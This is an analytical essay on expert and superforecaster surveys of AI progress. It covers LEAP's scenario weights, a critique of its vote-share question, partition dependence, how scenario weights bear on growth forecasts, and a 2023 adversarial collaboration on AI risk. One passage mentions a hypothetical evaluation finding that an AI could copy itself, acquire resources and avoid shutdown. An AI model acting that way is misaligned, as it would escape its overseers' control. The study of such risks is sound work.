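The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has answered a survey about once a month since June 2025 and is due to continue until 2028. It began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. According to Murphy and colleagues, experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explain their forecasts in writing.

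The Institute awards prizes for accuracy, so it prefers questions it can score. Published data will settle some of them, such as what share of American ride-hailing trips are driverless in 2030. For questions without such data, the Institute plans to ask the panel for its best estimate when the date arrives. The scenario question will be scored this way, which later caused a dispute about what the answers mean.

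| Scenario | AI's role at the end of 2030 | Examples of what it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | A capable assistant | Write a literature review as well as a good PhD student, do about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, book a family holiday |
| Moderate | An effective collaborator | More than in the slow scenario, but less than the best people in most fields |
| Rapid | A match for the best people, or better, in most fields | Write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, do years of research in days or weeks, outcompete any software engineer, develop cancer cures independently |

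In the slow scenario, AI rarely solves a difficult scientific problem in a new way, and its novels need heavy rewriting. Robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, but they are slower than most people and sometimes need help. All three scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if the AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than a professional's 2025 salary for the same working time. Panellists who expect something different from all three are supposed to choose the closest.

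These scenarios describe levels of ability on a single date, so they measure the pace of progress and give little direct information about takeoff. One forecaster may expect AI to improve steadily until it reaches the rapid level in 2030, while another may expect little change until 2029 and then a leap within months. Both would give the rapid scenario a high weight, even though they disagree about takeoff speed. Someone who expects a one-month takeoff in 2032 would give it almost no weight.

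### The weights people gave

In the first wave in summer 2025, the experts' mean answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. The Institute asked about the scenarios again between 9 February and 2 March 2026. The table shows each group's median, with the range of the middle half of its answers in brackets. The medians in a row may not add up to 100%. "AI experts" here means people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy.

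| Group, February 2026 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists (54) | 25% (15–40) | 50% (40–60) | 20% (10–30) |
| AI experts (126) | 20% (10–30) | 55% (45–61) | 23% (12–30) |
| Computer scientists (51) | 25% (15–31) | 51% (45–64) | 15% (10–25) |
| All experts (231) | 24% (12–31) | 50% (40–60) | 20% (10–30) |
| Superforecasters (55) | 26% (15–34) | 54% (48–62) | 15% (10–28) |
| General public (706) | 28% (20–35) | 49% (40–55) | 20% (15–29) |

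People disagree much more within each group than the groups disagree with one another. The groups' medians for rapid progress all lie between 15% and 23%, but a quarter of economists said 10% or less and another quarter said 30% or more. The first three waves showed a similar pattern on other questions. When the Institute compared pairs of professions, 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

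The rapid scenario is roughly comparable to the AI Futures Project's TED-AI, but slightly less demanding. The AI Futures forecasters gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the typical LEAP expert gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance by the end of 2030. The AI Futures forecast is nine months newer and assumes no deliberate slowdown, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

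### A second survey with lower weights

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put the same scenarios to a different sample between October 2025 and the end of February 2026. Several of these researchers also work on LEAP, whose February wave used a shortened version of the paper's survey.

| Group | Slow: Karger and colleagues | Slow: LEAP | Rapid: Karger and colleagues | Rapid: LEAP |
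|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 40% (17–60) | 25% (15–40) | 10% (7–20) | 20% (10–30) |
| AI experts | 30% (17–60) | 20% (10–30) | 15% (5–20) | 23% (12–30) |
| Superforecasters | 41% (30–66) | 26% (15–34) | 10% (5–15) | 15% (10–28) |
| General public | 30% (20–60) | 28% (20–35) | 19% (5–25) | 20% (15–29) |

The median economist gave rapid progress twice as much weight in LEAP, 20% compared with 10%. In odds, that is 1:4 compared with 1:9, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 would be enough to move someone from 10% to 20%. The difference may look bigger than it is, because the middle halves of the two groups overlap and people tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can double when only a few of them change their answers.

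Karger and colleagues suggest that differences in the samples or in timing could explain the gap. Economists made up 57% of their experts but 23% of LEAP's, and in both surveys economists gave rapid progress somewhat less weight than AI experts did. This difference in makeup helps explain the gap between the two surveys' totals for all experts, but it cannot explain a gap between the economists in one survey and those in the other.

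LEAP's economists may have given rapid progress more weight because of how they were chosen. LEAP recruited leading economists who work on AI, while the other survey also invited economists who study growth and technology in general, and famous economists such as Nobel laureates. People who choose to study the economics of AI may expect more from it than their colleagues do, or know more about what it can already do. But LEAP's superforecasters also gave rapid progress more weight, and superforecasters aren't divided by specialty in this way. Months of answering questions about AI may have influenced them. If so, it is odd that LEAP's members of the public, who also answer regularly, gave almost the same median as the public in the other survey.

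Timing looks like a weaker explanation. LEAP's February wave came at the end of the other survey's five months, so its respondents had seen newer AI systems. But LEAP's experts had already given rapid progress a mean of 23% in summer 2025, before the other survey began, compared with means of 14% for economists and 16% for AI experts in that survey. If growing optimism over the winter explained the gap, LEAP's summer figure should have been the lowest of the three. Differences between the samples therefore probably matter more, unless something about the question inflated LEAP's 2025 figure.

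### What the 2025 question asked

In 2025, the Institute asked panellists what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. This is different from asking how likely each scenario was, but the first version of the Institute's paper reported the mean answer for the rapid scenario as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

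Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. An election model that predicts 55% of the vote for Joe Biden does not give him a 55% chance of winning. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the two numbers could be. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a probability *p*, and expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share *b* to choose it if it doesn't. The average share they should expect is

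expected share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

In titotal's example, a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening, and expects about 85% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The panellist should therefore answer 35% (0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%). Reversing the formula gives the probability behind an answer of 23%.

| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Right answer for someone who gives rapid progress 23% | Probability implied by an answer of 23% |
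|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% | 23% |
| 95% | 5% | 26% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | 28% | 16% |
| 85% | 20% | 35% | 5% |

A panellist who answered 23% could therefore have thought rapid progress had a 23% or a 5% chance, depending on how much they trusted the rest of the panel.

The right answer also depends on how the Institute scores it. LEAP uses squared error for such questions, which rewards people for giving the average they expect. If it used absolute error, titotal's panellist would do best to answer 20%, the share they expect in the more likely case. Bouchard gives the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Practically all of them will agree on whether it has, so under squared error someone who puts the chance of an eruption at 51% should answer 51%, not 100% as Bouchard thought.

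Asking about votes works well for events that everyone will recognise, such as an eruption, but the scenarios are much vaguer. If AI can outperform every programmer in 2030 but still can't load a dishwasher, the panel might split between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and panellists would have to guess the split.

Probably few of them made these calculations. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and one respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, said afterwards that he had misread it. titotal suspects that many others did too, since the Institute itself had described the question differently in the text and a footnote. If every panellist had misread it as a question about their own probabilities, the original report would have been right, but nobody knows how many did.

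The Institute accepted part of the criticism. One of the paper's authors agreed that it should have said "best matching" in reporting its results, since a world that best matches the rapid scenario might still fall well short of it. By 2 December 2025, the Institute had also changed the main wording to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

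The Institute defended the question itself, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true and that a vote of the panel gives it something to score forecasts against. Ezra Karger, who worked on both surveys, said researchers should trust the panel's collective view more than that of one stubborn member who would say "rapid" whatever happened. He also argued that the error had no large effect on the paper's five main findings, each of which had other support. titotal agreed that the rest of the paper stood, but pointed out that only a handful of its 18 questions concerned AI progress in general and that readers were especially likely to quote this one.

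titotal's remedy is to ask panellists for their own probability of each scenario first, and then to ask how they expect the panel to vote. This seems clearly better. The first answer is the scenario weight that readers want, and the Institute can score the second. The criticism applies to the 2025 question. Karger and colleagues describe the answers from their own survey and from LEAP's February wave as probabilities that people assigned to the scenarios, so the February comparison may not suffer from the same problem.

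### How the list of options affects the answers

Bouchard also thought even the slow scenario assumed too much progress. It includes household robots that can do chores, while forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. Bouchard gave AI less than a one in 1,000 chance of having the abilities in the slow scenario by the end of 2030. One of the paper's authors replied that the slow scenario also covers anything slower, because panellists only choose the closest match, and that some people thought AI had already reached it. A single weight on the slow scenario therefore mixes disagreement about what AI can do today with disagreement about the future.

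Bouchard worried that an ambitious lowest option would pull everyone's expectations upwards. Psychologists have studied a related problem called *partition dependence*, in which people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories a question offers. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich compared two equivalent questions about the weather. The first asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. The second asked for the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Answers to the first leaned towards one half, and answers to the second towards one seventh.

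Fox and Robert Clemen found the same tendency in five more studies, published in 2005. They think people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it also appeared among decision analysts, whose work includes asking people for probabilities.

An equal split across three scenarios gives each 33%. A simple way to estimate the possible effect on LEAP is to treat each reported weight as a mixture of that equal split and the person's actual view. The table does this for the mean answers from 2025, treating them as probabilities for illustration.

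| Influence of the equal split | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (weights as reported) | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| A quarter | 26% | 54% | 20% |
| A half | 23% | 65% | 13% |

If the equal split accounted for half of each answer, the experts' underlying weight on rapid progress would be 13%. Their answers would also depend on which scenarios the Institute offered. Adding a fourth scenario in which AI hardly improves would reduce each scenario's equal share to 25% and lower the reported weight on rapid progress from 23% to 19%. Splitting the rapid scenario into two, one for AI that matches the best people and one for AI that far exceeds them, would raise the combined weight on rapid progress to 31%.

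Nobody knows how strong the effect was in LEAP. It cannot have been the only influence, because the moderate scenario got about half of the weight instead of a third. Some of the extra weight may be there because people who are unsure often choose the middle option. The answers are also only slight evidence that people who know less stay closer to an equal split. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the public's medians of 30%, 45% and 19% were closer to thirds than the economists' 40%, 50% and 10%, but in LEAP the public and the experts gave almost the same answers.

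Partition dependence does not readily explain the gap between the two surveys either, because both offered the same three scenarios. It could explain the gap only if it influenced LEAP's experts more strongly, but they seem at least as well informed about AI as the other survey's respondents.

It may instead have hidden some of the disagreement within each survey. Suppose one expert believes rapid progress has a 5% chance and another believes it has a 50% chance. If each reports a number halfway between that belief and an equal split of 33% per scenario, they will report 19% and 42%, which halves the gap between them.

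Showing different lists of scenarios to randomly chosen halves of the panel would test this. The Institute ran a similar comparison in a 2023 survey about human extinction by 2100. The median probability was 5% when people answered in percentages, and one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of other unlikely events. A LEAP author argued that this was mainly a problem with measuring very small probabilities. That is probably right, and a similar change would change the probability given to the rapid scenario far less. The author also said that LEAP was testing how the framing of its questions affects the answers.

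### Later waves and written reasons

In later waves, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about things closer to takeoff. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the fourth wave, in which the Institute asked how AI would affect AI research itself, because some experts believe that this could produce an explosion in AI's abilities. In the survey of April and May 2026, it asked when the rapid scenario would arrive, instead of whether it would arrive by 2030. If the Institute also asked for the date of the moderate scenario, the time between the two would directly measure takeoff speed. In the wave described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Institute asked how likely various harms would be if each scenario came about.

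The April–May survey also repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. It used a scale from Nate Silver on which 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. These changes are small for nine months, which is another reason to doubt that a few weeks' difference in timing doubled the weight economists put on rapid progress.

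Panellists' written reasons, which run to 1.7 million words for the first three waves, might show why they give such different weights. The clearest example comes from a LEAP question about how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems when the panel answered. A quarter of experts put the probability above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

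Those with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts mostly didn't mention his statement, or dismissed it as the kind of thing companies say. In Bayesian terms, the two groups gave the same evidence very different likelihood ratios. But forecasters may have settled on a number first and then looked for reasons to support it, so their written answers don't prove that the statement caused the difference.

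## How much scenario weights matter to growth forecasts

Economists in the LEAP survey gave rapid AI progress twice the weight that economists gave it in the survey by Karger and colleagues. Yet the median economist in each survey expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2020s. The weights have little effect on these forecasts because most economists expect growth to differ by only one or two percentage points between scenarios.

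Karger and colleagues designed their survey to find out whether experts disagree about growth because they weight the scenarios differently or because they expect different growth in the same scenario. They concluded that the second reason explains almost all of the disagreement.

### The survey and its growth forecasts

The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and 147 of them (3%) finished the survey. After checking eligibility, they kept 69 economists, 27 people who work in the AI industry and 25 who work on AI policy. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and the experts received $100 an hour.

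Most of the economists study growth or technological change, about a third study AI, and only two came from a list of famous economists. The participants were younger and more often European than the people invited, so the researchers adjusted for experience and location, which made little difference. No adjustment can rule out that economists willing to spend a working day on AI forecasts think about AI differently from their colleagues.

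Each respondent gave a probability for slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, then forecast growth in each scenario and overall. These answers let the researchers separate disagreement about how likely each scenario is from disagreement about growth within each scenario.

The table gives the median forecasts of yearly growth in US output. "AI experts" are the industry and policy groups together.

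| Scenario | Economists, 2025–29 | AI experts, 2025–29 | Economists, 2045–49 | AI experts, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Moderate | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Overall forecast | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

On average, the economists gave the three scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Weighting their median growth forecasts for the late 2020s by these probabilities gives about 2.5%, the same as their overall median. If a typical economist became certain of rapid progress, their forecast would rise by only 0.8 percentage points.

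The extra point of growth that economists expect with rapid progress would make the economy in 2050 about 25% larger than in their overall forecast. But even at the AI experts' 5.3% growth rate, output would take about 13 years to double, far longer than the four years in Christiano's test of takeoff.

Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by the time new technology takes to spread, the same reason Narayanan and Kapoor give for theirs. Karger and colleagues report that the economists also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some thought rapid progress could reduce growth by causing unrest or leading many people to stop working.

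Growth forecasts varied a good deal around the medians, especially among AI experts. In the rapid-progress scenario, the middle half of economists forecast growth of 3.0% to 4.5% for the late 2040s, while the middle half of AI experts forecast 3.1% to 10%. The typical economist was also very unsure, giving a 10% chance that growth in that scenario would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%.

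### The gap between two forecasters

Karger and colleagues illustrate their method with two imaginary forecasters.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on rapid progress | 40% | 10% |
| Growth with rapid progress | 8% | 6% |
| Growth otherwise | 2% | 2.4% |
| **Overall growth forecast** | **4.4%** | **2.76%** |

A's overall forecast is 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 2% = 4.4%, and B's is 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 2.4% = 2.76%. They are 1.64 percentage points apart.

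One way to find out how much of this gap comes from the weights is to give B the same weights as A and keep B's growth forecasts unchanged. B's overall forecast rises to 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 2.4%, or 3.84%. The weights then explain 1.08 percentage points of the gap, and the growth forecasts explain the other 0.56.

The answer changes if B adopts A's growth forecasts first. B's overall forecast then falls to 2.6% (0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 2%), because B thinks rapid progress is unlikely and A expects less growth than B does without it. Switching to A's weights then adds 1.80 points, which is more than the whole gap between the original forecasts.

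Weights matter more in the second calculation because it uses A's estimate that rapid progress would add six points to growth, while the first uses B's estimate of 3.6. Moving 30% of the probability to rapid progress therefore adds 1.8 points in the second calculation and 1.08 in the first. There is no reason to prefer either order, so a fair estimate is the average of the two, which attributes 1.44 points, or 88% of the gap, to the weights.

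### Dividing the variance among many forecasters

To apply the same idea to a whole panel, Karger and colleagues divide up the variance of its forecasts. Imagine picking a forecaster at random, picking a scenario according to that person's weights, and then drawing a growth rate from the range that the person thinks possible in that scenario. If someone did this many times, the growth rates would vary for four reasons:

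- Each forecaster is unsure how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario.
- Forecasters expect different average growth in the same scenario.
- Each forecaster is unsure which scenario will happen.
- Forecasters give the scenarios different weights.

In symbols, let *Y* be growth, *R* the scenario and *I* the forecaster. E means the average, V means the variance, and a vertical bar means "given". The four terms below are in the same order as the list:

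V[*Y*] = E[V(*Y* | *R*, *I*)] + E[V(E[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*)] + E[V(E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*)] + V(E[E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*])

Let *p* be a forecaster's weight on rapid progress, and let *d* be how much faster the panel as a whole expects the economy to grow with rapid progress than without it. The third term is *d*² times the average of *p*(1 − *p*), and the fourth is *d*² times the variance of *p*. Even large disagreement about weights therefore produces little variance when *d* is small.

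For forecasters A and B, the four parts account for about 8%, 3%, 78% and 11% of the variance. Disagreement about weights (11%) is several times as large as disagreement about growth within scenarios (3%). This is consistent with the result of swapping their answers.

The real experts gave the opposite result. These are the figures for growth in 2045–49.

| Source of variance | Economists | AI experts | All experts |
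|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within scenarios | 75.3% | 65.1% | 69.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within scenarios | 19.4% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.0% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Disagreement about scenario weights | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Nearly three quarters of the variance is uncertainty within individual forecasters. Of the part that is disagreement, only about 1% concerns the weights.

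Because variances are squares, they exaggerate this contrast. The standard deviation of all the experts' pooled forecasts is 2.24 percentage points. Disagreement about growth within scenarios alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.15 points, and disagreement about weights alone would produce about 0.12. The published figures imply that experts' weights on rapid progress have a standard deviation of roughly nine percentage points and that the panel expects rapid progress to add about 1.4 points to growth, and multiplying the two gives about 0.12 points.

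The same pattern held for household income, unemployment, wealth inequality and the share of adults in the labour force. Disagreement about scenario weights accounted for at most 0.8% of the variance for any group or outcome.

Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* quotes a Twitter thread about the study that attributes the whole 5.2% of variance between scenarios to disagreement about AI capabilities. This appears to be the economists' figure for growth in 2025–29, and only 0.3 of the 5.2 points come from disagreement. The other 4.9 come from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen. The mistake makes the weights look more important than they were, so correcting it strengthens the researchers' conclusion.

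### Merged scenarios and dropped forecasts

The survey asked for a range of growth rates overall and under rapid progress, but not under slow or moderate progress. To estimate the variance in those two scenarios, the researchers had to merge them and infer what each person expected in the merged scenario. Disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore counts as disagreement about growth within that scenario. This leaves out a large difference in scenario weights, because economists disagreed much more about the chance of slow progress than about the chance of rapid progress.

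The researchers also had to drop people whose answers were inconsistent, about 16% of economists and 13% of AI experts for growth in 2045–49. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects 8% growth with it and 2.5% without it. The difference between those two outcomes alone implies a standard deviation of 2.5 points. But if the same person is 80% sure that growth will be between 2% and 6%, that implies a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points, which contradicts the first answer. People who expect rapid progress to have large effects are more likely to give inconsistent answers, so dropping them probably makes the weights look less important than they are.

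A cruder calculation avoids both problems by keeping all three scenarios separate and using only the forecasters' central estimates. In the first row of the table, growth in each scenario stays at the group's median, while the weights change from a sceptic's (60% slow progress, 33% moderate, 7% rapid) to an optimist's (17% slow, 63% moderate, 20% rapid). These weights are close to the quartiles of the economists' answers. In the second row, the weights stay at 40% slow, 45% moderate and 15% rapid, while growth in every scenario changes from the group's lower quartile to its upper quartile.

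| What changes | Economists' growth forecast, 2045–49 | AI experts' growth forecast, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 2.4% to 2.8% | 3.3% to 4.0% |
| Growth within scenarios only | 2.1% to 3.2% | 2.4% to 5.9% |

By this measure, growth within scenarios matters about two and a half times as much as scenario weights among economists, and four or five times as much among AI experts. The second row somewhat exaggerates the difference, because someone with a low forecast in one scenario may not have a low forecast in the others. So the weights probably matter more than 0.3% suggests, but still less than disagreement about how each scenario would affect growth.

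### What the rapid scenario leaves open

The rapid scenario sets a minimum level of AI capability but no maximum. One respondent might imagine AI that barely outperforms people in most fields, and another might imagine superintelligence. If the second forecasts much higher growth, the method counts the difference as disagreement about economics, although the two are thinking of different technologies.

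Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it had a limited effect. Respondents whose written reasons departed from the scenario usually did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in intellectual work and slower progress in robotics. This is some evidence that they had a similar mixture of abilities in mind, but weaker evidence that they agreed on how far AI would exceed the scenario's minimum.

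The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the later growth forecasts are for 2045–49. Suppose two people both assume rapid progress by 2030, but one then expects superintelligence in 2032 and the other expects AI to stop improving. They have very different views of takeoff speed, but their disagreement would count entirely as disagreement about growth within the rapid scenario.

The earlier forecasts, by contrast, cover growth from 2025 to 2029, ending a year before the date the scenarios describe. Even an AI that transformed the economy immediately could arrive too late to affect growth in that period. The similar results for the two periods are therefore less reassuring than they seem.

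The researchers also capped growth at 10% in the pooled forecasts to keep a few very high answers from dominating the variance. But a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of 10% or more for 2045–49, assuming rapid progress. The cap reduces both the average effect of rapid progress and the disagreement about that effect, so it is unclear which source of disagreement it understates more.

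The weights matter so little partly because these experts expect AI to have small effects, so the result may not hold for people who expect explosive growth. If the experts thought rapid progress would add 14 percentage points to growth instead of 1.4, the same differences in weights would produce a standard deviation of about 1.3 points in their growth forecasts. That is slightly more than they now disagree about growth within scenarios, although disagreement within scenarios would probably increase too.

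The result also depends on the researchers having asked about growth. If they had asked whether AI would match the best people in most fields by the end of 2030, each person's forecast would have almost equaled their weight on the rapid scenario, and the weights would have explained nearly all of the disagreement. Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive are closer to this case than to the growth forecasts, so the study gives little reason to think that weights are unimportant in disputes about AI timelines.

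### Capabilities or economics

Karger and colleagues present their result as evidence against a claim by the economist Tom Cunningham, who wrote in a 2025 essay that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters differed mainly over how fast AI's abilities would improve, and much less over AI's present economic impact, how quickly people would adopt it, or how well its services could replace those that humans provide.

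In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) writes that after two years of work on the economics of AI, he felt he had never really asked himself what would happen if computers could do everything humans can do. When he did, he concluded that computers might reach that point and that things "would go bananas" if they did.

If he could work on AI for two years as a specialist without taking such abilities literally, some respondents may have forecast 3.5% growth without fully imagining the rapid scenario. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to those rates. Still, respondents spent hours on their answers and named particular obstacles, so inattention is unlikely to explain the whole result.

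The spread of published forecasts gives Cunningham some support. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) reports estimates from 0.1% to 30% for what AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade. Daron Acemoglu projects that AI will raise American productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years, while Anton Korinek's scenarios include growth of 18% a year. Shenk's first explanation is that economists disagree about which jobs AI can automate. Karger and colleagues agree that Acemoglu and the optimists share much of their economic theory but apply it to very different levels of AI ability and adoption.

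*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) instead attributes the split largely to "weak links", the steps in production that hold up all the others. If making a product takes ten equally long steps, one after another, an AI that completes five of them instantly makes production twice as fast, and one that completes nine makes it ten times as fast. Further improvement at those nine steps can't speed up production, because the tenth still takes as long as before. The essay discusses work by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who estimate that AI will raise output by about 4% by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100.

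Weak links can support either side, depending on why the tenth step is slow. If AI cannot do it, the dispute is about capabilities, as Cunningham says. If AI could do it but the law requires a person, or customers prefer one, the dispute is about economics. Some obstacles are hard to classify. For example, an economist may say that power plants take years to build, and an optimist may reply that a sufficiently capable AI would build them faster.

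The survey's rapid scenario removes many obstacles that come from AI's own limits, but the median economist still forecast growth of only 3.5%. Economists who gave rapid progress above-average weight also had only slightly higher overall growth forecasts than the rest. This is good evidence that convincing economists of rapid progress by 2030 would not be enough to make most of them expect explosive growth.

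The evidence is weaker for AI that goes far beyond the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues looked at the written reasons given by the fifth of respondents with the highest overall growth forecasts for 2030. Some expected scientific breakthroughs that would overwhelm every other influence on growth. Others wondered whether output from space would count towards American GDP, or whether the United States would still exist. These respondents seem to have imagined much more powerful AI than did the economists who worried about trade wars and building times. If so, part of what Karger and colleagues call disagreement about economic effects is the disagreement about capabilities that Cunningham had in mind.

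The two sides are also describing different groups of people. Cunningham's claim covers the full range of published forecasts, including those of people in the AI industry who expect far higher growth than anyone's median in this survey. Three quarters of the economists and AI experts who answered gave rapid progress a probability of 20% or less, and most expected rapid progress to have modest effects. In a group with more people like forecaster A, the weights could account for most of the disagreement under the same method.

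A better test would describe superintelligence explicitly and ask both groups how fast the economy would grow in the five years after it arrived. Cunningham would be wrong about the main source of disagreement if economists still said 4% while people in the AI industry said 30%. Similar answers from the two groups would mean that he was right and that the weights matter far more than they did in this survey.

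## Whether argument and new evidence bring forecasts together

The people in the growth survey worked alone and never had to defend their forecasts to one another. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the dangers of AI and gave them eight weeks to argue, but their forecasts barely changed.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

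*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100, so their forecasts concern takeoff only indirectly.

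Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. In an earlier tournament they had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and they had explained their reasons well. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended some of this second group.

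Both groups read background material, heard from AI experts, and debated in writing and on video calls.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

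The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. But the organisers chose participants because they disagreed, and most had probably thought about the subject for years. People with less settled views might have changed their forecasts more.

### Powerful AI this century

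The two groups agreed about one milestone, AI outperforming people at the intellectual work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%.

The two groups disagreed about what would follow. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked them when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median forecast was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

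The sceptics' two answers imply a very slow takeoff. If powerful AI exists by 2100 but does not become the main force until 2450, the gap is at least 350 years. This is only a rough reading, because the two medians may come from different people and AI could be extremely capable without anyone giving it power. Some sceptics also thought that AI would need strong physical abilities to have severe effects, or that a long tail of tasks would still require humans.

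The groups also used different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Eight weeks of discussion about AI gave neither group much reason to change its reference class.

### Why good cruxes were scarce

The participants also looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would change their views. If there were no such finding by 2030, the concerned group would be reassured, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities.

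Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

Arithmetic helps to explain why cruxes do so little to bring forecasts together. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 25% chance and another gives it 1%, and both think a certain test result is 30% likely. Each person's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they would make with and without that result, weighted by its probability. So the average gap after the test is still 24 points, unless the test could leave the second person more worried than the first. The test can be expected to narrow the gap only if they disagree about how likely the result is.

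This is a problem because the two sides often expect the same things in the short term. In the earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters agreed about many near-term developments but disagreed about extinction. Participants in the 2023 study found that near-term economic effects and most advances in AI's abilities made weak cruxes. Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding something to bet on for much the same reason.

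One of the more informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence, though it could be simple conformity.

### A threefold acceleration

In a small 2025 pilot survey with the Institute, METR asked 18 respondents how likely AI progress was to become at least three times as fast. This meant effective compute growing by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

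METR defined the growth in effective compute between two AI models as the increase in computation a team would have needed to match the later model with the algorithms available when the earlier one was developed. The team would have about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale. For example, if the later model used twice as much computation as the earlier one, and its algorithms needed half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

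A threefold acceleration is a bigger change than it sounds. If effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, it grew a millionfold in those six years. At three times the pace, the same growth would take two years, which means growing a thousandfold a year.

| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |

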